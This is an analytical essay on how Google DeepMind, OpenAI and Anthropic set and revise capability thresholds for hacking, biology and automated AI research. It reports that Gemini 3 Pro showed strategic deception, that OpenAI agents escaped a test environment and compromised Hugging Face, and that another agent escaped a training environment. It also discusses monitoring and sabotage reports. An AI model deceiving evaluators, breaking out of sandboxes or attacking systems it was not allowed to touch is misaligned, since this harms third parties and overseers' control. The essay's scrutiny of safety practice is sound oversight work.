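Google DeepMind's leaders have given dates elsewhere. Shane Legg, a co-founder who helped lead work on the first framework, said in October 2023 that there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2028. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which the company published in April 2025, described the timing as highly uncertain but found it plausible that by 2030 AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, estimated that spring that human-level AI was five to ten years away. At Davos in January 2026 he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade.

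Later versions of the framework cite the April 2025 paper for its methods of protecting models, but do not repeat the date it gives. The two kinds of document are compatible. An AI that could do most of what skilled people do could also help an amateur with biology or automate simple cyberattacks. Anyone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2028 should therefore give those CCLs at least a 50% chance by then. Legg's estimate and the claim that the risks would come well after early 2025 together imply that models would more likely than not reach the first CCLs between 2025 and 2028. The test results reported so far fit that range, since they include a false alarm in August 2025 but no confirmed CCL by February 2026.

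Legg's estimate is harder to dismiss as a pitch to today's investors than most such statements, because he has given roughly the same date since about 2011, before Google bought the company. That consistency also means the estimate reveals little about what he has learned from recent models.

### Leaving the judgement to the company

Like the other labs, Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and its framework has become vaguer about who makes the decision. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review the response to an alert. The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph that names no councils and leaves the decision to release a model to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, notes that this version was the only one to appear without a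 press release. The company described the changes in a few lines added to its post from the previous September.

The company concedes in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Its outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts reviewed the finding and judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation. The argument is reasonable, but the outside testers had no say in whether it was sufficient.

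Under version 3.1, the company can also treat the fact that competitors already offer similar models with weaker safeguards as a reason to release a dangerous model. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it still far from the CCL, the company may move the threshold. A threshold that triggers too early should be moved, but unless Google DeepMind publishes each change, outsiders who see a new model trigger no alert won't know whether progress has slowed or the threshold has moved.

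## OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold and the 2026 training pause

Google DeepMind's models triggered warnings for hacking for about eleven months, but the company judged that they had not reached the threshold itself. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that its new model Astra had crossed the higher of the company's two hacking thresholds. OpenAI's policy defined that level of ability but did not specify what safeguards a model at that level would need.

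### High and Critical

OpenAI uses the same two levels for biology, hacking and automated AI research. An ability counts as High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (systems with decent defences), or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended systems without human help. These exploits use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target "given only a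 high level desired goal".

OpenAI requires High models to have safeguards against theft, misuse by customers and, before large-scale internal use, the models' own misbehaviour. Its only requirement for Critical models, as in biology, is to halt development until it has specified the safeguards.

### What the missing safeguards implied

OpenAI may have left this gap because it thought the level was distant or because it did not know what to write. A sentence elsewhere in the policy favours the first explanation. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". It gave no date, but it had also promised to review the policy at least once a year, so it probably expected at least one more review before any model became Critical.

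The prediction was wrong. OpenAI published the policy in April 2025, and that version was still in force 479 days later, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its new practices.

AI progress was probably faster than OpenAI expected. In November 2025, OpenAI forecast that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By the end of November 2026, AI had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But OpenAI was also slow to revise its policy. In February 2026 it released its first model at the High threshold for hacking, which left Critical as the only hacking threshold not yet reached, and it had not published a new version of the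 policy by the policy's anniversary in April.

If OpenAI took its promise to halt literally, the missing safeguards would also put an upper limit on how likely it thought a Critical model was. Suppose specifying the safeguards in advance would have cost $10 million in staff time, and halting development to write them later would have cost $500 million. A lab that declined to prepare would then have put the probability of needing them below 2%. In practice, OpenAI kept training on a smaller scale and described its Critical safeguards 25 days after the first warning. If it had foreseen this option, it might have expected writing them later to cost only $20 million, and its failure to prepare would be consistent with any probability up to 50%. The sentence about updating the policy first is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's expectations than the missing safeguards.

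### From warning to crossing

OpenAI has warned the public three times that its models were close to a threshold. In June 2025, it described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. On 10 December 2025, it said it was planning as though new models could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025). The third warning, on 7 August 2026, was about Astra.

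| Warning | Crossing, by OpenAI's decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: approaching High in biology | July 2025: High safeguards applied to ChatGPT agent | About a month |
| 10 December 2025: planning for High in hacking | February 2026: first model treated as High | 53 to 80 days |
| 7 August 2026: Critical hacking ability not ruled out | 1 September 2026: Critical confirmed | 25 days |

None of these gaps is long enough to build major safeguards from scratch. Anthropic needed at least seven months for its biological safeguards. OpenAI's policy requires work on safeguards to start once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, so either the work began well before the public warnings or OpenAI could adapt safeguards it already had. OpenAI says it did adapt some, building Astra's protections against hacking on those it had strengthened with every release since February.

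The December warning contained little private information about the future. SC Media reported that OpenAI's models had solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November. Anyone who had seen those scores could have guessed that the models were close to the High threshold. OpenAI could also plan "as though" a model could be High without thinking that it probably would be, because a lab that releases models every few months loses a lot if its safeguards are late.

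The August warning gave outsiders information about Astra, which they had not been able to test. Because OpenAI had already built the model, the warning was closer to an early test result than to a forecast.

### How much the definition leaves to judgement

OpenAI based its case for calling Astra Critical on tests and expert assessments. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, it broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system.

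This is strong evidence of skill, but the definition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI does not say how many. Its policy lets it decide by "holistic judgment" instead, and it used that discretion to apply the stricter label to Astra.

OpenAI may have used the same freedom less cautiously a few weeks before the warning about Astra. In that earlier case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) described this as an autonomous cyberattack. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and every earlier model below Critical. It is unclear whether one of its models had already reached that threshold.

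One argument for rating the incident Critical is that AI agents had attacked a real company without a person directing them. The argument against depends on terms that OpenAI leaves undefined, so people could agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about its level. High already covers complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so an attack counts as Critical only if the target was better defended than that and the strategy was new. It is also debatable whether agents in the middle of a hacking test were pursuing "only a high level desired goal".

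OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. That claim is relevant to the danger posed by customers' use of the model, but not to the model's capabilities. OpenAI's policy calls for testing models with their refusals largely removed so that safeguards do not hide what the models can do.

The people who decide whether a model is Critical are not independent of OpenAI's leadership, which appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, can overrule the group, and can make decisions without it. The 1 September date therefore marks when OpenAI decided to call a model Critical. Someone who read the same definition more strictly could choose an earlier date.

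The promise to "halt further development" was flexible too. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI could argue that it had not found the model to be Critical, or that the new requirements were the missing safeguards. Either argument fits the policy's wording, which doesn't define what counts as development or how detailed the safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

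### Whether the pause was a forecast

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A pause is a more credible signal than a published warning because the lab gives up training time in a close race.

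The timing suggests that the Hugging Face incident prompted the two-week pause, rather than OpenAI's conclusion that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, but the company did not reach that conclusion until the night of 6 August. Some staff may have suspected it earlier, but OpenAI dates the pause from the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reported that the incident prompted the pause.

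Most labs would pause to fix an embarrassing security failure, whatever they expected of future models. Suppose the probability of pausing after such a failure is 0.9 for a lab that expects Critical models soon and 0.7 for a lab that doesn't. A reader who was 50% confident that the lab expected Critical models soon should then be only 56% confident after seeing it pause.

The longer hold on the largest run is somewhat better evidence of what OpenAI expected. That run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI wanted stronger protections in place before it trained them. It restarted the run on 28 August, once those protections were ready and four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI was evidently waiting until it could build models at that level more securely, rather than trying to avoid building them. This suggests that it expected the next ones to be at least as dangerous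 as Astra.

At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold annual growth in effective compute, a lab that loses two weeks misses about 15% growth. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computing power and monitored all of it, its useful work would fall by a sixth, which a lab growing at the same rate would make up in about 19 days. The real delay would be shorter because OpenAI does not monitor everything. These delays matter to a company racing its rivals, but a lab with fairly long timelines could also have accepted them to avoid another incident.

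Most of the monitoring covers training and tests of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the warning about Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all of that model's work with tools, but this extension was also a response to a model it had already built.

OpenAI also made Astra less useful to some customers. It initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers and warned that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged this would hinder some people trying to fix vulnerabilities. These restrictions are good evidence that OpenAI believed its finding about Astra, since a lab exaggerating for publicity would have had less reason to annoy its customers.

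OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that this pause also followed an incident, in which an agent escaped from a training environment.

Anthropic's delay that November is easier to read as a forecast. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular security incident had prompted the decision. He was also campaigning for the whole industry to slow down, so the delay helped his case. Even so, the delay was longer than OpenAI's two-week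 pause and came before anything had visibly gone wrong.

### If a rival gets there first

While a lab pauses, a competitor may release a similar model with weaker protections. OpenAI's policy would then let it lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is changing its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share information to show that they are.

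The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less once a similar model is available without them. The weakness is that OpenAI would then need to be only somewhat more careful than its least careful competitor, and would decide for itself whether that competitor's model had reached the threshold.

The clause shows that OpenAI thought a rival might get there first, but adding it took almost no effort, so OpenAI could have included it even if it thought this was unlikely. The possibility of a rival getting there first also affects what we can infer from OpenAI's spending. In the earlier example, spending $10 million on a safeguard that prevents a $200 million loss implied a probability of at least 5%. If OpenAI thought there was an even chance that a rival would make the safeguard unnecessary, the safeguard would prevent an expected loss of only $100 million, and building it anyway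 would imply a probability of at least 10%.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in any of its three notices about Astra between 7 August and 1 September. It made its requirements stricter each time.

### A shared limit based on perplexity

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a way to measure how far development had gone.

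Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the passage has *N* tokens and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the one that actually came in place *i*, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

with *n* equal to *N*. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI measures it on some of its own computer code that it keeps out of training, after the main stage of training and before later stages such as reinforcement learning.

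The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a score of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, according to the same article.

Pachocki also expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He gave no date, but OpenAI's data allow a rough estimate. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, a lab would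 go from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in about five to six months. At the earlier rate, it would take around three years.

The shorter estimate depends on less than ten months of data, and the acceleration may not last. Even so, Pachocki wrote that he was extrapolating from recent progress, so his forecast implies months rather than years. The Preparedness Framework is much less specific about when models will become dangerous.

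Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Supporting a limit without a specified level commits a lab to very little, and as Constantin noted, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

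OpenAI gave up more by publishing the scores, which Pachocki acknowledged would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for sharing them despite the real disadvantage to itself. But the scores also show a sevenfold acceleration, which investors would be pleased to see. A lab whose progress had stalled would have been much less likely to publish them, so the disclosure is better evidence that OpenAI is improving quickly than that it is willing to stop.

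Perplexity has several weaknesses as a basis for a common limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with log probabilities that sum to −100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 1.00 and 0.80 per token. Labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and several people at OpenAI replied that this would be easy.

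Other problems are harder to fix. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a lab could deliberately worsen its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. He added that a limit on the main stage of training would leave later stages unrestricted, and that labs would keep finding better methods while they waited.

Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, raised similar concerns and gave evidence for one of them. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a log-perplexity near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from later training, so a limit based on perplexity would have treated the two models the same. Kaplan warned that such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

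Anthropic had an interest in objecting, because its models would look closer to any limit that ignored the difference in tokens. But Kaplan also published Anthropic's scores, which gave its rivals information, and suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs. Any shared limit would require some arrangement of that kind, since each lab currently measures perplexity on its own private code.

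## Thresholds for AI that does AI research

Automated AI research differs from the other dangers in the policies because it affects when the others arrive. If models take over much of the work of improving models, they will reach the thresholds for biological weapons and hacking sooner than past trends suggest. The labs' definitions of this capability are therefore the closest their policies come to a view of how fast AI could progress.

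### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic added its threshold in October 2024. A model would reach it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it could bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. The company would judge the first condition from the model's performance on representative tasks.

A model would reach Anthropic's threshold if Anthropic observed or projected 1,000-fold growth in one year in the effective compute of the world's most capable model. That is about two years of growth at the 35-fold yearly rate Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. Two years at that rate multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The rounding makes little difference, since 1,000-fold growth at the earlier rate takes 1.94 years.

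Doubling the overall pace requires research itself to go more than twice as fast. AI researchers can find better methods, but they can't easily make chip factories appear sooner. If computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, better methods have to supply the remaining 290-fold or so, where they used to supply 8.4-fold (2.8 from more efficient training, times 3 from improvements after training). The speed-up in methods is

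ln(290) / ln(8.4) ≈ 2.7

This puts Anthropic's threshold close to one that Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought proposed the following spring. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), he argued that labs should regard AI as very dangerous if it could make their software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. A lab that had been halving the computing power it needed for a given model every 12 months would then halve it every four. Davidson wanted labs to pause earlier, at a twofold speed-up, unless they already had strong protections. A lab following Anthropic's definition would reach that twofold speed-up well before it reached the threshold.

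### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI has raised its threshold since 2023. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, and gave the example of finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for training. At the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Anthropic estimated, the whole field made a gain of that size about every eight months.

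Since April 2025, OpenAI has defined a model as Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. The change is reasonable because a model could find one large efficiency gain by luck and never find another. But a single gain would also give a much earlier warning than several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed.

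The High level has changed too. A model now reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model that still scored High after safeguards. The 2025 version requires only stronger security for a model that reaches High in self-improvement.

Google DeepMind also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if the company's use of it in AI development has substantially accelerated progress. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities" at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and AI could meet the first standard years before the second.

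| Threshold | What AI must do | Baseline | What the lab would then require or recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | Fully automate an entry-level researcher's work | – | ASL-3 security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (2025) | Cause two years of progress in one | 2018–24 average | At least ASL-4 security |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Match a mid-career assistant for every researcher | 2024 | High-standard security |
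| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Do superhuman research, or produce a model generation five times as fast for several months | 2024 | A halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2026) | Substantially speed up AI progress | "Historical rates" | Security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation (2026) | Fully automate any AI research team at similar cost | – | Security level 4 |

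Google DeepMind takes its security levels from a five-level scale by the think tank RAND.

### What the definitions take for granted

OpenAI assumes in its High level that people will keep directing research, with AI working under them. Anthropic assumes in its entry-level threshold that AI will take over whole jobs, starting with the most junior. Google DeepMind makes no assumption in its acceleration level about how people and AI divide the work, but it can confirm that AI has reached that level only after progress has sped up, which is late for a warning.

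Google DeepMind also expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows. A thief who took only the weights would then gain less, which the company gives as a reason not to recommend the most costly security at the acceleration level.

All three labs need some idea of how fast they would have progressed without AI's help. Google DeepMind makes the unusual argument that its own rate of progress is good evidence of what its models can contribute to AI research, because it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into that research than it does. When it tests for biological or hacking risks, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model. The argument is sensible, but the public cannot see Google DeepMind's evidence.

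The more distant thresholds include numbers (the 1,000-fold growth and the fivefold speed-up), while the nearer ones ("an entry-level researcher" and "a mid-career assistant") do not, because speed is easier to quantify than a junior colleague's competence. Since labs don't describe nearby thresholds more precisely than distant ones, the amount of detail doesn't reveal what they expect.

Safeguards fit the expected pattern better. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into AI R&D-4, for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work, and AI R&D-5, for AI that accelerates AI progress. It specified the safeguards for AI R&D-4, but for AI R&D-5 it gave only a minimum and said it might need more. This suggests it expected to need the AI R&D-4 safeguards first. The split also relaxed the security requirement for AI R&D-4. In October 2024, Anthropic had expected to need security against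 governments for either capability, but after the split, AI R&D-4 required only the weaker ASL-3 security.

### From an entry-level researcher to the whole staff

If a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic could conclude that it was below both thresholds without further testing.

METR measures something similar, called a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and a doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, the horizon passed two hours in July 2025 and eight hours in February 2026. The shortcut was therefore probably failing by early 2026, although METR's tasks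 differ from Anthropic's and completing half of them is not the same as mastering a wide range.

Anthropic's statements fit this timing. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would have liked. It had said the same about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that its case for safety would not rest only on its judgement about the threshold.

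Anthropic had made a cannot-rule-out finding for biology nine months earlier. For AI research it came close but never made one.

Fourteen days after the announcement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold from its policy, in a wider rewrite that also withdrew several commitments. It kept the acceleration threshold, which a model would now reach if it could compress two years of 2018–24 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities as a whole.

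By July 2026, Anthropic had two tests for the threshold. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the rate of progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing research, and the doubling looks likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic's example starts from 9-fold growth a year (threefold from computing power and threefold from better methods), so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth a year (9 × 9).

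The replacement test allows for higher costs, so it is easier to meet than Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly equal costs. If the price of a given amount of AI work fell tenfold a year, a fivefold difference in cost would take about eight months to close.

Anthropic's new acceleration test is harder to meet than the old one. The old test required progress at twice the average rate for 2018–24. Now progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. If that fastest rate were one and a half times the old average, doubling it would require three years of average progress in one year, compared with two under the old test. The new test also excludes speed-ups that come entirely from extra staff or computing power, whereas the company's 2024 numerical test measured only growth.

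Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the old threshold, although the timing makes it look likely that it made the threshold vaguer because Claude was getting close. It was also much easier to show that Claude had not reached the new threshold, since nobody thought in February 2026 that Claude could double the pace of AI progress. But ASL-3 security had been in place since May 2025, and the sabotage reports already included much of what AI R&D-4 required in a written case. Version 3.0 also introduced regular Risk Reports and a separate threshold for models that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, neither of which depends on whether Claude can replace a junior researcher.

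A better explanation is that Anthropic found it could not measure the entry-level threshold and moved the attached obligations elsewhere. It conceded that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible", but it had not added one for AI research by July. The old policy would eventually have obliged Anthropic to announce that it could no longer rule out that Claude could do an entry-level researcher's job. The new policy does not require this announcement, which would have given outsiders a useful date.

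### OpenAI's dated goals

OpenAI has given dates for automated research, though not in its safety policy. Sam Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that "we think it is plausible that by September of next year" the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant", and by March 2028 "a legitimate AI researcher". These quotations come from Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), a repost of an Engadget article.

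Journalists covering the same event described the dates differently. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* described them as aims, while The Information called them a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki. Altman's "plausible" is weaker than a prediction, because an event with a 30% chance can be plausible. But he also called the goals the "core thrust of our research program", and a company is unlikely to organise its research around dates it expects to miss.

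On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal, "according to our measurements". By its definition, a research intern is an AI system that people direct and that can complete well-defined tasks in research, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. Altman's original sentence had left "intern-level" undefined, so OpenAI could choose a definition that its models met.

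By METR's measurements, public models in November 2026 had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three eight-hour working days, so it is credible that a model can do some well-defined tasks lasting a few days. However, a time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time, and that failure rate might be unacceptable in a human intern. The goal should still count as met by OpenAI's definition, and probably by any reasonable definition of "well-defined tasks".

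The goal also implied a rate of progress. To grow from one hour in March 2025 to "a few days" (24 to 32 working hours) in September 2026, task length would have to double 4.6 to 5 times, or once every 3.6 to 3.9 months. If Altman already had tasks of that length in mind, he was implicitly forecasting almost exactly the trend that METR later measured.

The same trend makes the date for the automated researcher less surprising. If the figure of 27 hours in November 2026 doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 590 hours in March 2028, or three and a half months of full-time work. Harvey (2025) explained in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the planned system would handle entire research projects, and many projects take about that long. OpenAI could therefore meet its date without runaway acceleration, but the current trend must continue and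 extend to work whose results are hard to check. METR finds that models are improving at such work too. According to Fortune, the system would also choose its own research questions. In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI could meet its 2028 goal without crossing its Critical threshold, because a legitimate researcher doesn't have to be superhuman. But OpenAI could run a great many copies, which together might produce new models at five times the 2024 pace. The company evidently takes this possibility seriously, since its first main goal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, includes both building the automated researcher and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop".

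If Critical safeguards are due by March 2028 and take at least as long as Anthropic's biological safeguards, which took seven months, OpenAI has to start building them by August 2027. Readers will be able to judge what OpenAI expects better by whether the coming rewrite of its framework describes these safeguards than by another change to the threshold.

### How much of the research AI already does

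By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio does not show whether OpenAI has reached the High threshold, which roughly describes an assistant for each researcher. The threshold depends on how much AI helps, and agent-workdays include all the work agents do, even a day spent on a failed experiment.

Even useful extra work speeds up progress less than proportionately, because researchers also wait for experiments to run and share a limited supply of chips. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. If the pace rose with the square root of labour, for instance, four times the labour would double the pace, and a fivefold speed-up would take 25 times the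 labour.

Anthropic has published a figure closer to what its own threshold measures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Claude models, so bias in how they judge their own work could make the estimate too high or too low.

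Suppose that Claude's 26% took no time at all and people did the rest at their old speed. Research would then go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. On the same formula, AI has to take over half the work to double the pace of research, and 63% to reach the 2.7-fold speed-up in methods that Anthropic's 2024 arithmetic implied. A fivefold speed-up would take 80%. Davidson thinks that even a threefold speed-up would probably require automating more than 75% of research tasks, somewhat above the two-thirds that the formula gives. The formula also leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people lead, so the true speed-up in August could have been more than 1.35.

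On these figures, Anthropic was probably still short of its threshold in August, but Claude's share of the work was rising quickly. The ratio of work led by Claude to all other work went from about 1:99 to 26:74 in six months, a 35-fold increase. If the ratio kept growing at that rate, Claude would lead 90% of the work by about February 2027, close to the early 2027 marker in Anthropic's safety roadmap. But two data points are a poor basis for this projection, and the last tasks to automate are likely to be the hardest. In the month Anthropic removed its entry-level threshold, Claude led less than 1% of its research, by the company's own later estimate. The rapid growth came afterwards, so the company was not hiding a model that already did much of its work.

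### Whether OpenAI's Critical level would come too late

The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress would occur before OpenAI had to halt. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress immediately reaches five times the 2024 pace and stays there. Those assumptions give exactly two and a half years of progress, which would multiply effective compute about 7,000-fold at Anthropic's estimated growth rate.

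The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| How research speeds up | What "several months" means | Progress before the threshold, at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to five times the 2024 pace | Three months | 1.25 years |
| Jumps to five times the 2024 pace | Six months | 2.5 years |
| Starts at the 2024 pace and doubles every six months | Six months | 6.5 years |

In the last row, research would reach Anthropic's threshold, double the 2024 speed, after only six months, having made about nine months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. It would reach five times the 2024 speed after 14 months and ten times after 20, when it would also reach OpenAI's threshold. The essay's main point therefore still holds after its arithmetic is corrected, and a gradual acceleration makes the problem worse.

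OpenAI could reply that a superhuman research agent would trigger the threshold sooner. The essay gives this little weight because such an agent would already outperform the best human researchers, and the policy names no test for one. There is also no independent check. The essay notes that self-improvement was the only tracked danger in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card that outside evaluators did not assess.

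The essay also argues that nobody can measure a fivefold acceleration, because OpenAI does not define a generation of models. OpenAI's own example is the step from o1 to o3. It unveiled o1 in September 2024 and o3 14 weeks later, but customers who got the o1 preview that September waited 31 weeks for o3. A fifth of the time between the two models could therefore be about three weeks or about six.

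Measurement is a bigger problem for Anthropic, however. The essay cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that puts the doubling time of training efficiency between 4.5 and 14.3 months. A lower threshold gives more warning, but a twofold speed-up could easily go undetected within that threefold range, whereas a fivefold one would be hard to miss.

Davidson proposes measuring over a longer period. A lab would look for three years' worth of software progress within 18 months, check every two months, and use experiments and staff surveys to find out whether AI was the cause. This makes a chance burst of progress less likely to trigger a pause, but it also slows the lab's response. Where AI is very likely the cause, he would accept a year's worth of progress in six months as the threshold.

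The essay instead proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. Two months is roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The essay predicted that models would reach this threshold in about two years. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. Starting from METR's figure of 27 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach 330 hours in about 13 months, at the end of 2027. That is some three months before OpenAI plans to have its automated researcher.

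## Anthropic's withdrawal of its higher-level commitments in February 2026

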